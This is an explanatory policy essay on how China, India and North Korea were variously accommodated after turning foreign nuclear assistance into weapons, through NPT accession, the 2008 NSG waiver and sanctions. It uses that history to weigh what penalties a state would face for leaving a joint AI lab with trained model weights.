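# How states that turned nuclear assistance into weapons were later accommodated, and what this implies for leaving a joint AI lab

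## What does it mean to accommodate a state that turned nuclear help into weapons?

China, India and North Korea each built nuclear weapons after other countries had helped them develop nuclear technology. China first tested a bomb in 1964, India in 1974 and North Korea in 2006. Other states have since treated them very differently. China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1992, as one of the five members with the legal status of a nuclear-weapon state. India has never joined, but in September 2008 the main exporting countries exempted it from a rule that had kept it out of the nuclear market. North Korea joined the treaty, left it in 2003 and is still under United Nations sanctions. Accommodation here means any later step by which other states stop penalising a state for having built weapons, from sanctions relief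 to legal recognition. China and India have obtained it, but North Korea has not.

This history is relevant to a joint AI lab, an organisation through which several states would develop advanced AI together. A member might quit and keep what it had gained there, above all the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The other members would presumably threaten to punish a state that did this. A government thinking of leaving will then ask how long the punishment would last, since it may accept for five years a penalty it could not bear for thirty. China joined the NPT a little over 27 years after its first nuclear test, and India got its exemption 34 years after its own. North Korea has waited about twenty years so far, but China and India had not yet been accommodated in these ways twenty years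 after their first tests either. The comparison is rough because the penalties differed, but it is a reason not to take North Korea's isolation as proof that punishment can be permanent.

### The treaty: a bargain, a date and a way out

The NPT opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970 with 46 parties. It now has 190, according to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*.

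The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published in full by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help any other state make them (Article I). Everyone else promises not to make them, receive them or seek help in making them (Article II), and agrees to inspection (Article III). In exchange, all parties keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it agree to do so (Article IV). All parties also agree to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI).

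Under Article IX(3) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. How the state got the bomb and what it did afterwards make no difference. China first tested about 26 months before the cut-off, so it qualified when it acceded on 9 March 1992, even though it had refused to sign in 1968 and called the treaty discriminatory. India first tested more than seven years after the cut-off, and North Korea almost forty years after. Under the treaty both are non-nuclear-weapon states, however many warheads they own, and India could join or North Korea rejoin only by giving its warheads up. South Africa, which had secretly built six devices, dismantled them before it acceded in 1991.

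Changing the date would take an amendment under Article VIII. A majority of all parties would have to vote for it, including all five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty and every party then on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so any one of the five could block it.

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party makes that judgement itself, but it must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. The article sets no penalty for leaving and does not require the state to return equipment or material it acquired as a member.

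North Korea is the only state to have used the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause. It gave notice on 12 March 1993 and suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before withdrawal would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that only that one day of the notice period remained. Whether the withdrawal was lawful remains in dispute, though the Arms Control Association points out that the UN and the IAEA have since called on North Korea to return, which implies that they regard it as outside the treaty. At the treaty's 2005 review conference, the parties discussed how to stop a withdrawing state from using technology it had obtained as a member, a question the drafters had left open in 1968.

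### Inspectors and exporters

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA describes them as an early warning and a trigger for other responses. They do not physically prevent diversion, so their effect depends on how governments respond to a warning.

How much of a country safeguards cover depends on its status under the NPT. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty must accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. The five recognised weapon states make voluntary offers, in which each puts forward facilities of its choosing and the agency picks among them, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*. India, Pakistan and Israel, all outside the treaty, have agreements that cover only particular items. Nuclear Engineering International's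 *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that at the end of 2024 the agency concluded that those items had stayed in peaceful use in all three countries. A country can meet that standard and still have an arsenal, because its agreement doesn't cover the weapons material.

The other institution that matters is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which exporting governments agree on common rules for nuclear trade. It was formed in response to India's 1974 test, which by its own account showed that a recipient could misuse technology transferred for peaceful purposes. Members sent the IAEA their first common guidelines in January 1978. The group now has 48 participating governments and adopts its guidelines by consensus, so one member can hold up a change.

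*The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025), a briefing from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, sets out the group's central condition today. A non-nuclear-weapon state may receive the listed items only if it has full-scope safeguards, which cover all its nuclear material. This goes further than Article III(2) of the NPT, which requires a supplier only to make sure that the particular material involved is under safeguards, including material that the recipient processes or produces in supplied equipment. The group's members could not agree on the wider condition in the 1970s and adopted it only later. India could not open all its nuclear material to inspectors and go on making bombs from some of it, so to receive the items it needed either to disarm or to obtain an exception.

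### Four degrees of accommodation

People often speak of a state being "accepted" as a nuclear power, which runs together several decisions that different bodies take.

1. Tolerating the arsenal. Other governments stop trying to reverse the weapons programme, usually without admitting it. Each can do so alone. In the 1980s, the Arms Control Association recounts, the United States ignored Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.
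2. Lifting sanctions. Whoever imposed the penalties removes them: a national government for its own measures, and the Security Council for those of the UN. Each of the Council's five permanent members has a veto there, and they are the same five states that the NPT recognises.
3. Reopening nuclear trade. Suppliers again sell reactors, fuel and equipment. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American records, notes that India lost much of the foreign technical assistance behind its civilian programme after 1974. The NSG's decision of 6 September 2008, usually called the NSG waiver, let it back into the market.
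4. Granting legal status. The state enters the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state and keeps its weapons. China did this in 1992, as did France, and the 1967 date shuts out anyone who tested later.

A state can receive some of these without others. India has its trade back but no legal status, and a government can tolerate another state's arsenal while keeping sanctions on that state. The list does not cover states like South Africa, which disarmed first, because other states had no arsenal left to accommodate.

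The degrees of accommodation also differ in how easily other states can withdraw them, and a would-be leaver should care about that as much as about getting them. Tolerance can end when a government changes or a war ends. China's legal status is almost irrevocable, because removing it would take a treaty amendment that China could block. Exporting states could in principle withdraw India's trading rights, but the contracts their companies would lose give them a reason not to. North Korea has neither trading rights nor legal status, and it is debatable whether it is tolerated, since governments still demand that it disarm but have lived with its bombs for years.

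### What help each state received

The Soviet Union helped China with civil nuclear research from 1954, and in October 1957 it agreed to help China develop an atomic bomb. It had withdrawn its last nuclear advisers by August 1960, and China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water needed to run it. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974.

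The Soviet Union trained North Korean scientists and, in the mid-1960s, provided a small research reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea later built a larger reactor there itself, and it first tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The three cases differed more than this summary suggests. The Soviet Union knew that it was helping China make a weapon. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, a history based on Chinese and Russian archives and on interviews, describe an agreement of 15 October 1957 under which the Soviet Union was to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium compound to start the plant. Shen and Xia believe that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was repaying Mao Zedong for support in a power struggle in Moscow. Earlier Soviet help had been for peaceful use only, although Mao intended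 from the outset to use it to develop weapons.

Soviet help with weapons was limited. Soviet specialists could lecture only on a bomb design from 1951, and the Soviets never sent the teaching model. In a letter of 20 June 1959, the Soviet leadership withheld the model and the design data, citing the Geneva talks on banning nuclear tests (Wilson Center's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959)). Shen and Xia put more weight on Khrushchev's alarm at China's shelling of the island of Jinmen, off Taiwan, the year before. In the same letter, the Soviets offered to keep helping China produce fissile material, which they called the basis for making weapons. By then China had already gained much that the Soviets could not take back. The man who headed China's Institute of Physics in the 1950s remembered its nuclear specialists growing from about 60 to 6,000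 in the two and a half years that the chief Soviet adviser spent there.

India's plutonium, by contrast, came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and whether India broke its word is still disputed. The deal predated IAEA safeguards. As Arms Control Wonk (2005), a specialist blog, explains, Canada relied on India's assurance that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. A critic of the later American nuclear deal with India, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2006), says that India cheated and that it now admits the 1974 device was a test of a weapon design.

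India held that peaceful purposes could include explosions, for instance in engineering. *Indian Nuclear Explosion* (Schneider, 1974), an American diplomat's cable from the day of the test, records that Washington had rejected this reading in a 1970 note to India, and that the Indians did not agree. Schneider also found no deceit in Indian officials' public statements about their nuclear policy. So the promise was vague, but by 1970 India knew how one of its suppliers understood it.

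North Korea's weapons programme has relied less on foreign reactors than on its own. *North Korea's Plutonium Infrastructure*, by the research organisations VERTIC, CNS and RUSI, models the country's plutonium supply and traces the weapons material to a home-built reactor that has run on and off since 1986. It counts nothing from the Soviet reactor, whose spent fuel contains much less plutonium, of a kind less suited to bombs. *North Korean Nuclear Facilities After the Agreed Framework* (Braun, Hecker and colleagues, 2016) puts the home-built reactor's output at up to 6 kilograms of plutonium a year. The reactor's director told visitors from Stanford University that North Korea had designed and built it without outside help.

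That is an official's boast and can't be taken entirely at face value. The reactor is a smaller version of Calder Hall, a British design of the 1950s, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Yongbyon reactor and fuel cycle* (2014) notes that North Korea bought many goods for it abroad. Pakistan may also have helped with the other route to a bomb, enriched uranium. The Nautilus Institute's *NDRC Nuclear Notebook* repeats a journalist's description of a CIA report that said Pakistan supplied centrifuges in 1997. This third-hand account is weak evidence, and it has no bearing on the plutonium.

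The three also differed in their NPT status when they tested. China exploded its bomb nearly four years before the treaty existed, and India had never joined. Only North Korea had joined and then withdrawn, which makes it the obvious precedent for a member leaving a joint AI lab, although most of what it left with was its own work. China is a closer match for a member that leaves with knowledge from shared work. Its physicists had worked at Dubna, a nuclear research institute that the Soviet Union shared with its allies, and one of them, Wang Ganchang, was the institute's vice director until he left in February 1960.

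## What did China gain and accept when it joined the NPT in 1992?

The NPT counts any state that tested a nuclear weapon before its cut-off date as a nuclear-weapon state, whether or not it has joined, so China had qualified since the treaty opened in 1968. Because any state could join at any time, the 27 years between China's first test and its accession on 9 March 1992 reflect China's own reluctance rather than a delay imposed by other states. By joining, China took on duties and gained little recognition that it did not already have.

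China's status as a nuclear-weapon state had practical value even before it joined the treaty, because the safeguards rule for exports in Article III(2) did not apply to sales to China. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011) describes the country's first nuclear power plant, at Qinshan near Shanghai, which began trial operations in December 1991. The plant had a West German cooling pump, a Japanese containment vessel, French display instruments and an American turbine control system. India, which first tested a nuclear device after the treaty's cutoff date, could buy very little such equipment abroad.

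Joining brought China one legal gain, the power to block amendments. Until 1992 the members could in theory have changed the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state without China's consent. China also got a vote at the 1995 conference on the treaty's future, where it supported extending the treaty indefinitely.

### From denouncing the treaty to joining it

In 1963 the Chinese government argued that the effect of nuclear weapons on peace depended on who held them, and that the greater the number of socialist countries that had them, the better. It refused to sign that year's treaty banning all but underground tests. In June 1968 the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, called the NPT "a big nuclear collusion" between the United States and the Soviet Union. It complained that the two superpowers wanted to bind everyone else while their own arsenals kept growing.

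China was more cautious in practice. Its foreign minister, Chen Yi, said in 1965 that it was unrealistic to ask China to help make atomic bombs. Over the next few years, China reportedly turned down requests from Egypt and Libya.

In October 1971, seven years after the first Chinese test, the UN transferred China's seat from Taiwan's government to the government in Beijing. Beijing also gained a permanent place on the Security Council and a veto, and the other members did not ask it to disarm or sign the NPT first. The dispute over the seat was about which government represented China and was older than the bomb, so the transfer should not be counted as forgiveness for the bomb. Still, it gave China a seat among the great powers long before China had any interest in the treaty. Taiwan had signed and ratified the NPT in China's name, and Beijing declared both acts void when it acceded.

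The change began when China wanted foreign reactors. It opened talks with the United States on nuclear cooperation in 1981, but Washington soon suspended them because China was exporting nuclear material without safeguards. China joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984 and adopted a policy of requiring safeguards on its nuclear exports. The two governments signed their agreement in 1985, but Congress required the president to certify China's conduct before American exports could begin, and the agreement took effect only in 1998. China's own safeguards agreement entered into force on 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA.

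In August 1991, a foreign ministry spokesman announced that China would join the NPT "in principle". The legislature's standing committee debated accession in October but did not approve it until 29 December. China joined the Zangger Committee, which lists the exports that need safeguards under the treaty, in 1997, and the NSG in May 2004.

Zhang (2015), in *From Opponent to Proponent*, criticizes earlier scholarship for looking only at the size of this reversal and neglecting the gradual steps behind it. Those steps matter here because some important ones came before China joined, and others came long after it had gained everything membership could give it.

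### Why China moved in 1991

France had announced in June 1991 that it would accede. Like China, it had stayed out of the treaty since 1968, although it promised then to behave exactly as members did, according to the Arms Control Association. Its announcement left China as the only one of the five recognised weapon states with no plan to join. China still joined before France, which completed its accession on 3 August 1992, according to Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992), a British parliamentary record. China's accession statement does not mention France, but a government would be unlikely to say publicly that it was following another.

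China also needed to repair its reputation. Western governments had curtailed high-level contact after the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative treats the decision on the NPT as part of China's effort to restore normal relations. China announced the decision while the Japanese prime minister was visiting Beijing, which supports this interpretation. In November, James Baker, the American secretary of state, became the most senior American to visit since the killings.

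China was also under pressure over its exports. On 11 July 1991, a month before the announcement, the US House of Representatives voted 313 to 112 to attach conditions to the renewal of China's normal trade terms in 1992. One required China to end missile and nuclear exports to countries with suspected weapons programmes. American officials worried about a reactor China was building in Algeria and about its dealings with Iran and Pakistan. When Baker raised Algeria and Iran in Beijing, his hosts repeated that China would join the treaty by March 1992. They would not promise to stop exports described as civilian, and pointed out that France had bid for the same contract in Algeria.

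That exchange suggests that accession was partly a substitute for what Washington wanted more. The treaty prohibited help with weapons but allowed China to go on selling reactors under safeguards, so China gave up less by signing than it would have by dropping its customers. American pressure may also have delayed accession. China's legislature ended its October session without approving the treaty, just after American officials had accused China of nuclear cooperation with Iran, though the timing alone doesn't prove a connection.

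Chinese officials said their view of the treaty had changed. The spokesman who announced the decision said that China's past objections were well known but that "things have changed". In October a vice-minister, Liu Huaqiu, told legislators that the treaty had done much to curb the spread of nuclear weapons, despite some weak points. Officials would have said this whatever their motives, but China did have an interest in limiting that spread, because a state that has the bomb gains when its neighbours do without it. Chinese leaders had worried openly since the early 1970s that Japan might build one.

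*The Evolution of China's Nonproliferation Policy since the 1990s* attributes China's policy over the whole period to a growing recognition of the threat from proliferation, concern for China's image, a wish for stable relations with the United States, and American efforts to influence China's behaviour. That seems right, but these factors explain different things. China's own interest in a world with few nuclear powers had been growing for two decades, which can explain why it was willing to join but not why it joined in the month it did. France's announcement, the trade votes in Congress and the isolation after 1989 are better candidates for explaining the timing, but there is no good way to separate their effects because they all fell within about two years.

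### What China accepted and what it kept

Joining the NPT obliged China not to help other states make nuclear weapons (Article I), to require safeguards on its nuclear exports (Article III(2)) and to negotiate on disarmament (Article VI). It did not change inspections inside China, which had already volunteered civilian facilities under the 1989 agreement and did not have to open any others.

Britain, one of the three governments that received accession papers, published the text China submitted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *First Supplementary List of Ratifications, Accessions, Withdrawals, Etc., for 1992* (1992). In it, China declared that it did not advocate, encourage or engage in proliferation. Most of the rest concerned what other states should do. China wanted the countries with the largest arsenals to be the first to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons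 and to cut their arsenals drastically. It called on all nuclear-weapon states to promise never to use the weapons first, as it had done in 1964. It also said that states with nuclear weapons abroad should withdraw them and that the major space powers should stop developing space weapons.

China did not offer to limit its own arsenal in the statement, and the treaty did not require it to. On 31 January 1992, five weeks before accession, a foreign ministry spokesman had said that China would join in disarmament once the United States and Russia had reduced their arsenals to its level. At the time, cuts that deep could only have been a long way off.

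China also went on testing. On 21 May 1992, ten weeks after it joined, it set off an explosion of about one megaton, its largest underground test. It had carried out four more tests by October 1994. The October 1993 test was the first by any country for a year, and President Clinton responded by ordering officials to prepare for a possible return to American testing. None of these Chinese tests broke the NPT, which doesn't prohibit nuclear-weapon states from testing. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 but, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Disarmament China*, has not ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either.

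China took on heavier export obligations after it joined the NPT. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists them along with domestic export-control laws and the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised weapon states to bring that protocol into force. The largest rule change came when China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004. Until then it could sell a reactor to Pakistan as long as that reactor was under safeguards. As an NSG member it had to require full-scope safeguards, which cover all of the buyer's nuclear activities and which Pakistan does not accept.

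### Whether membership changed its exports

If inclusion improves behaviour, China's exports should have improved after it joined, because the treaty regulated them. Its record before 1992 was bad. American intelligence indicates that China gave Pakistan a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. In the same decade it sold 60 tonnes of heavy water to South Africa, uranium to Argentina and Brazil, and 130 to 250 tonnes of heavy water to its rival India, all without safeguards. India probably used the heavy water in reactors that produced plutonium for its weapons programme. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* observes that some of China's actions in that decade would have clearly violated the NPT had it been a party.

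After 1992, most of the Chinese nuclear sales that caused trouble were milder. Two days after its legislature approved the treaty, China had agreed to sell Pakistan a 300-megawatt power reactor, subject to IAEA inspection. In January 1995 it began supplying enriched uranium for India's Tarapur reactor. India could find no other seller and had promised not to extract plutonium from the spent fuel. The NPT allowed both sales, though each undercut the other suppliers' efforts to isolate a country outside the treaty.

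The serious exception came in 1995, when a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges at a laboratory that was not under safeguards. China, now a member of the treaty, had again helped a weapons programme, or at least failed to stop one of its companies from doing so, though the magnets were much less help than a bomb design. The United States chose not to impose sanctions after China promised in May 1996 not to assist unsafeguarded facilities.

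China retreated from nuclear cooperation with Iran in stages. In September 1992 a Chinese official said China had refused to sell Iran a research reactor because of "technical difficulties"; Western officials suspected that it wanted to protect its trade terms with the United States. The following July it agreed to build Iran a power plant, but it never carried out the deal. In autumn 1997 it promised Washington not to begin any new nuclear cooperation with Iran, a pledge that the Wisconsin Project's *China* records among sixteen years of Chinese assurances on proliferation. That pledge cleared the way for implementing the 1985 agreement, and so for the American reactor sales China had wanted since the beginning of the 1980s.

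China made its big concession on Iran five years after joining the NPT, in return for something the treaty had not given it. In 1984, while negotiating for American reactors, China had likewise decided to join the IAEA and put safeguards on its exports. Its conduct began to improve eight years before it joined the treaty, and improved fastest when another state was withholding a benefit China wanted. Membership probably helped, because it gave critics a written promise to cite and gave China's diplomats a reason to restrain exporters at home. But judging by the dates, American bargaining contributed more than membership itself.

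Even the NSG's stricter condition left room for exceptions. In 2010 Pakistan announced that China would build two more reactors at its Chashma site. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the original contract to 2003, a year before China joined the group, and China's foreign ministry said the deal was consistent with its obligations. If the contract covered those two reactors, China could treat the sale as a commitment made before it joined; otherwise, it was a sale that NSG members had agreed not to make.

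### The arsenal China has now

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts China's stockpile at about 620 warheads. The Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s, so on these figures the arsenal has roughly tripled in six years. All five recognised weapon states are adding to their arsenals, but only China is doing so significantly. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

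These numbers are less certain than they look. China has never published the size of its arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues, who work from the forces they can observe, could match the Pentagon's count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. American projections have also been badly wrong before. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half of the present American stockpile. Few analysts doubt that the arsenal is growing, however. China has built three large silo fields, and it has neither denied them nor said much about them.

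Nuclear trade may now contribute to this growth. China has enough fissile material for about 1,000 warheads, and making many more would take new plutonium. It is building two fast-breeder reactors at Xiapu that can produce plutonium suitable for weapons, and Russia has supplied the first fuel. The Pentagon believes that China intends to use its new plutonium facilities for warheads. China says the reactors are purely civilian, and some experts consider them a very inefficient way to make weapons material. Outsiders can't easily check, because China has not reported its separated plutonium to the IAEA since 2017. If the Pentagon is right, China is again getting help from Moscow with its weapons, and the NPT does not prevent this because Article III(2) does not cover such exports.

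In February 2026 an American official also accused China of carrying out a nuclear test with an explosive yield on 22 June 2020. China's ambassador called the charge "completely groundless".

China never agreed to keep its arsenal small, so its build-up does not by itself show that including it in the treaty failed. It accepted a duty under Article VI to negotiate on disarmament, which it still says it supports step by step. Many non-nuclear states think that all five recognised nuclear states have neglected that duty, and an expansion on this scale is hard to reconcile with its spirit. The reasons for the build-up also appear to have little to do with the treaty. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy, traces it largely to a belief in Beijing that appearing weak was inviting American assertiveness, according to Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*.

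### Whether there was anything to forgive

China had broken no non-proliferation treaty when it built its bomb, and the Soviet Union had knowingly helped it do so. Like China, France tested before the NPT's cut-off date, and hardly anyone describes French accession as forgiveness.

In 1991, other governments' grievance against China was about its exports, and they let the matter drop when it joined the NPT. China did not have to account for the bomb design or the uranium it had apparently given Pakistan, and Article I bound it only from the day it acceded. In that respect, China's accession in 1992 looks more like an amnesty for a supplier than acceptance of a new nuclear power.

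The United States and the Soviet Union had accepted China as a nuclear power earlier, when they drafted the treaty. By August 1967, when they presented identical texts, five states had tested nuclear weapons, and the final definition of a nuclear-weapon state covered all five. The drafters could have left China out, but China would not have supported a treaty that required it to disarm. China therefore gave up nothing in return for its status, because it already had the bomb when others wrote the rule. A member of a joint AI lab would be in a different position, since it would have agreed to the lab's rules before it gained the capabilities it might later take away.

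## How did India move from sanctions to a nuclear trade exemption?

After India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, Canada and the United States accused it of breaking its word to the countries that had helped it. Schneider recorded that India had promised the Americans that their heavy water for the CIRUS reactor would serve "research into and the use of atomic energy for peaceful purposes". The test used plutonium from CIRUS, and India called it a peaceful explosion. In 2008, both suppliers joined in the decision to let India back into the nuclear market.

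### Was the 1974 explosion peaceful?

India's view that peaceful purposes could include explosions was less unusual at the time than it sounds now. The United States and the Soviet Union had both set off nuclear explosions to test their use in excavation or releasing natural gas, and Article V of the NPT promises members the benefits of peaceful explosions. India had also been fairly open about its position. Canada learned in 1968 that India might be developing a device, according to the National Security Archive, and in May 1973 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi said that Indian studies of peaceful uses extended to the "ecological and geological aspects of nuclear explosives".

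American officials considered a peaceful explosives programme "tantamount" to a weapons capability, presumably because a device that can move earth can also destroy a city. The NPT likewise bars non-nuclear-weapon states from making any nuclear explosive, whatever its purpose. But India had not signed the NPT, and its 1956 promises contained no such ban.

On the wording alone, then, India had an arguable case. Its reported admission that the device was a weapon design weakens that case, and so does its later use of CIRUS. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, the reactor produced much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile, which isn't a peaceful use even on India's own reading.

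The suppliers were partly to blame. According to the Wilson Center, Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, in June 1974 that American safeguards had been "lousy". Sharp asked what they should now tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy, and Kissinger apparently had no answer.

Nobody settled the dispute. India ran CIRUS without IAEA safeguards until it closed the reactor in 2010, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) waiver contains no reference to India's 1974 nuclear test.

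### What the tests cost India

Canada cut off nuclear exports soon after India's 1974 test, but other countries took much longer. By 2008, the United States had refused nuclear trade with India for about 30 years, while most other suppliers had done so for only about 15, according to *Missed Opportunity* (Squassoni 2008). Most suppliers started later because the Nuclear Suppliers Group did not make full-scope safeguards a general condition of supply until 1992. The restrictions on India therefore tightened over time, and the near-complete embargo lasted less than half of the 34 years between the test and the exemption.

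The embargo hurt India's power stations but did not stop its weapons programme. George Perkovich, a scholar of India's nuclear programme, wrote in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal* that India mined too little uranium for its reactors, and that by 2008 the shortage had sharply reduced their output. In May 1998 India conducted nuclear tests again, and this time it said openly that they were weapons tests.

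American law then required President Clinton to impose economic sanctions. He cut off most aid, arms sales and government-backed credit, and the United States opposed loans to India from institutions such as the World Bank. Within months, Congress gave him power to waive some of these measures. President Bush lifted most of the rest on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, and did the same for Pakistan. The economic sanctions had lasted a little over three years, and the ban on nuclear trade continued for another seven.

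### From the joint statement to the inspectors

On 18 July 2005 Bush and India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they wanted to change the national laws and international rules that kept India out of nuclear trade. The Bush administration had not consulted France or Russia, although it knew both were sympathetic. According to Perkovich, the deal's champions persuaded Bush to instruct his negotiators not to constrain India's strategic capabilities, largely because they wanted India as a counterweight to China. The instruction practically ruled out the two concessions arms controllers most wanted from India, an end to producing fissile material for weapons and accession to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

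India's main task was to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones. In March 2006 it published a list of civilian facilities that included 14 of its 22 power reactors, with separation to be complete by 2014 (Srivastava 2008, *NSG Waiver for India*). The list left out the other eight and an unfinished fast breeder reactor, which can produce more plutonium than it consumes. India chose which reactors to list, and it also decides whether future reactors are civilian or military. Srivastava expected it to build all new power reactors on the civilian side, which would eventually put about 90 percent of its facilities under safeguards.

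American law still prohibited the trade, so Congress made an exception in the Hyde Act of December 2006. The act requires the United States to halt nuclear exports if India tests again. The two governments then negotiated a cooperation agreement, usually called the 123 agreement after the section of American law that requires one. It allows termination for any reason with a year's notice but sets no penalty for a test. The Hyde Act binds only the American government, so India could accept the agreement while denying that it had accepted the act's conditions.

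Singh faced opposition at home even with these terms. The communist parties saw the deal as submission to the United States and withdrew their support from his government in July 2008, so it had to win a confidence vote to survive.

On 1 August 2008 the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement for India's civilian facilities. Srivastava calls these safeguards permanent, but the Indian government told its public that the agreement also allowed it to take "corrective measures if necessary", in the words of an Indian Embassy statement. The agreement mentions such measures in connection with an interruption of foreign fuel supplies but does not define them. Critics feared that India might use them to take reactors out of inspection. Mohamed ElBaradei, the agency's director general, had welcomed the deal on the day it was announced, before its terms were negotiated. Perkovich thinks this undercut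 efforts to strengthen the terms.

### How the suppliers reached consensus

Any one of the NSG's 45 members could have stopped the waiver. When they met in August 2008 to consider an American draft, they proposed more than 50 amendments. They met again in Vienna on 4 September, and the opposition shrank over the next three days, according to an account Srivastava wrote two days after the decision.

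Britain, France, Japan and Russia supported the draft, but seven countries had still not agreed by the end of the first day. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, then issued a statement repeating India's commitments. The chief American negotiator, John Rood, said that it had given the talks the "necessary reassurance and momentum". The second day's session ran until half past two in the morning. By then the main dispute was over whether the text should end all cooperation automatically if India carried out a nuclear test. Switzerland and New Zealand accepted a revised text, but Austria and Ireland did not. China, which wanted another round of talks, reportedly encouraged them. Bush reportedly telephoned the Chinese president, Hu Jintao. China's delegates stayed away on the last day, and after three more hours Germany, which chaired the meeting, announced a consensus.

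Squassoni counted only a dozen changes in the final text and considered them superficial. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, condemned what it called "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on six governments that had openly opposed the deal.

Pressure explains part of the result, and Perkovich adds a commercial motive. The United States, France and Russia hoped to sell reactors. Germany sold few nuclear goods but did not want India to disfavour its companies in state contracts, and Sweden wanted to sell India arms. Diplomats and parliamentarians from smaller countries told him they thought the deal was very damaging, but their leaders and businesses feared the consequences of opposing it. They also said their governments would have stood with Germany if it had demanded tougher terms. They had reason to excuse themselves after giving way, but their account is plausible. A veto protects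 a rule only if some member is willing to be blamed for using it, and none of the small states wanted to be the last one holding out.

The US Congress still had to approve the 123 agreement. Squassoni thought this was unlikely to happen in the few days left in the session, but Congress approved the agreement on 1 October.

### What would happen if India tested again

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), which contains the text of the waiver, lists steps that India has "voluntarily taken", including continuing its moratorium on nuclear tests. It then introduces the exemption with the words "Based on the commitments and actions mentioned above", which are the only link between the moratorium and the right to trade. The same sentence continues "without prejudice to national positions thereon", so each government can keep its own view of what India has promised and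 what should follow if India breaks the promise.

If any member thinks circumstances call for consultations, the members are to meet and follow paragraph 16 of the group's guidelines. According to Srivastava, paragraph 16 applies when a recipient carries out a nuclear test or violates its safeguards agreement, and under it the members decide by consensus whether to end cooperation.

So an Indian test would lead to a meeting but would not automatically end trade. At the meeting, France or Russia could block a joint decision to stop trading. Any supplier could still stop on its own, because the waiver permits sales without requiring them, and the Hyde Act would require the United States to do so. If no other supplier stopped, India would lose only its trade with the United States, which might not be its most important supplier.

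The waiver is stricter about where the goods go. Suppliers may export only for peaceful purposes and only to civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. Separate rules still govern exports of sensitive technology, chiefly for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium.

India had chosen its own words carefully. *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008) called the moratorium "voluntary, unilateral", and after the NSG's decision, Mukherjee called the result a "clean waiver". Srivastava explains that India wanted to be able to respond if China, Pakistan or the United States resumed testing. Some Indian experts also doubt that their country can rely on its thermonuclear weapons without more tests. India has not tested since 1998, but an Indian government looking for a reason to test could cite the American accusation that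 China tested in 2020.

The table sets out the whole exchange, with the limits on each item.

| | Item | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| **India gave** | Safeguards on 14 of 22 power reactors and other listed facilities | Eight reactors and the fast breeder stayed outside |
| | An Additional Protocol, giving inspectors wider powers | Civilian facilities only |
| | A continued moratorium on nuclear tests | Voluntary, with no automatic penalty in the waiver |
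| | Export controls matching the NSG's, and no transfers of enrichment or reprocessing technology to states without it | The UN already required strong export controls |
| | Support for a treaty to end production of fissile material for weapons | India could keep producing in the meantime |
| **India received** | The right to buy reactors, fuel and dual-use equipment | For safeguarded civilian facilities only |
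| | The right to reprocess imported nuclear material | In a dedicated plant under safeguards |
| | Freedom to keep and enlarge its arsenal | No recognition under the NPT |

### The argument over the bargain

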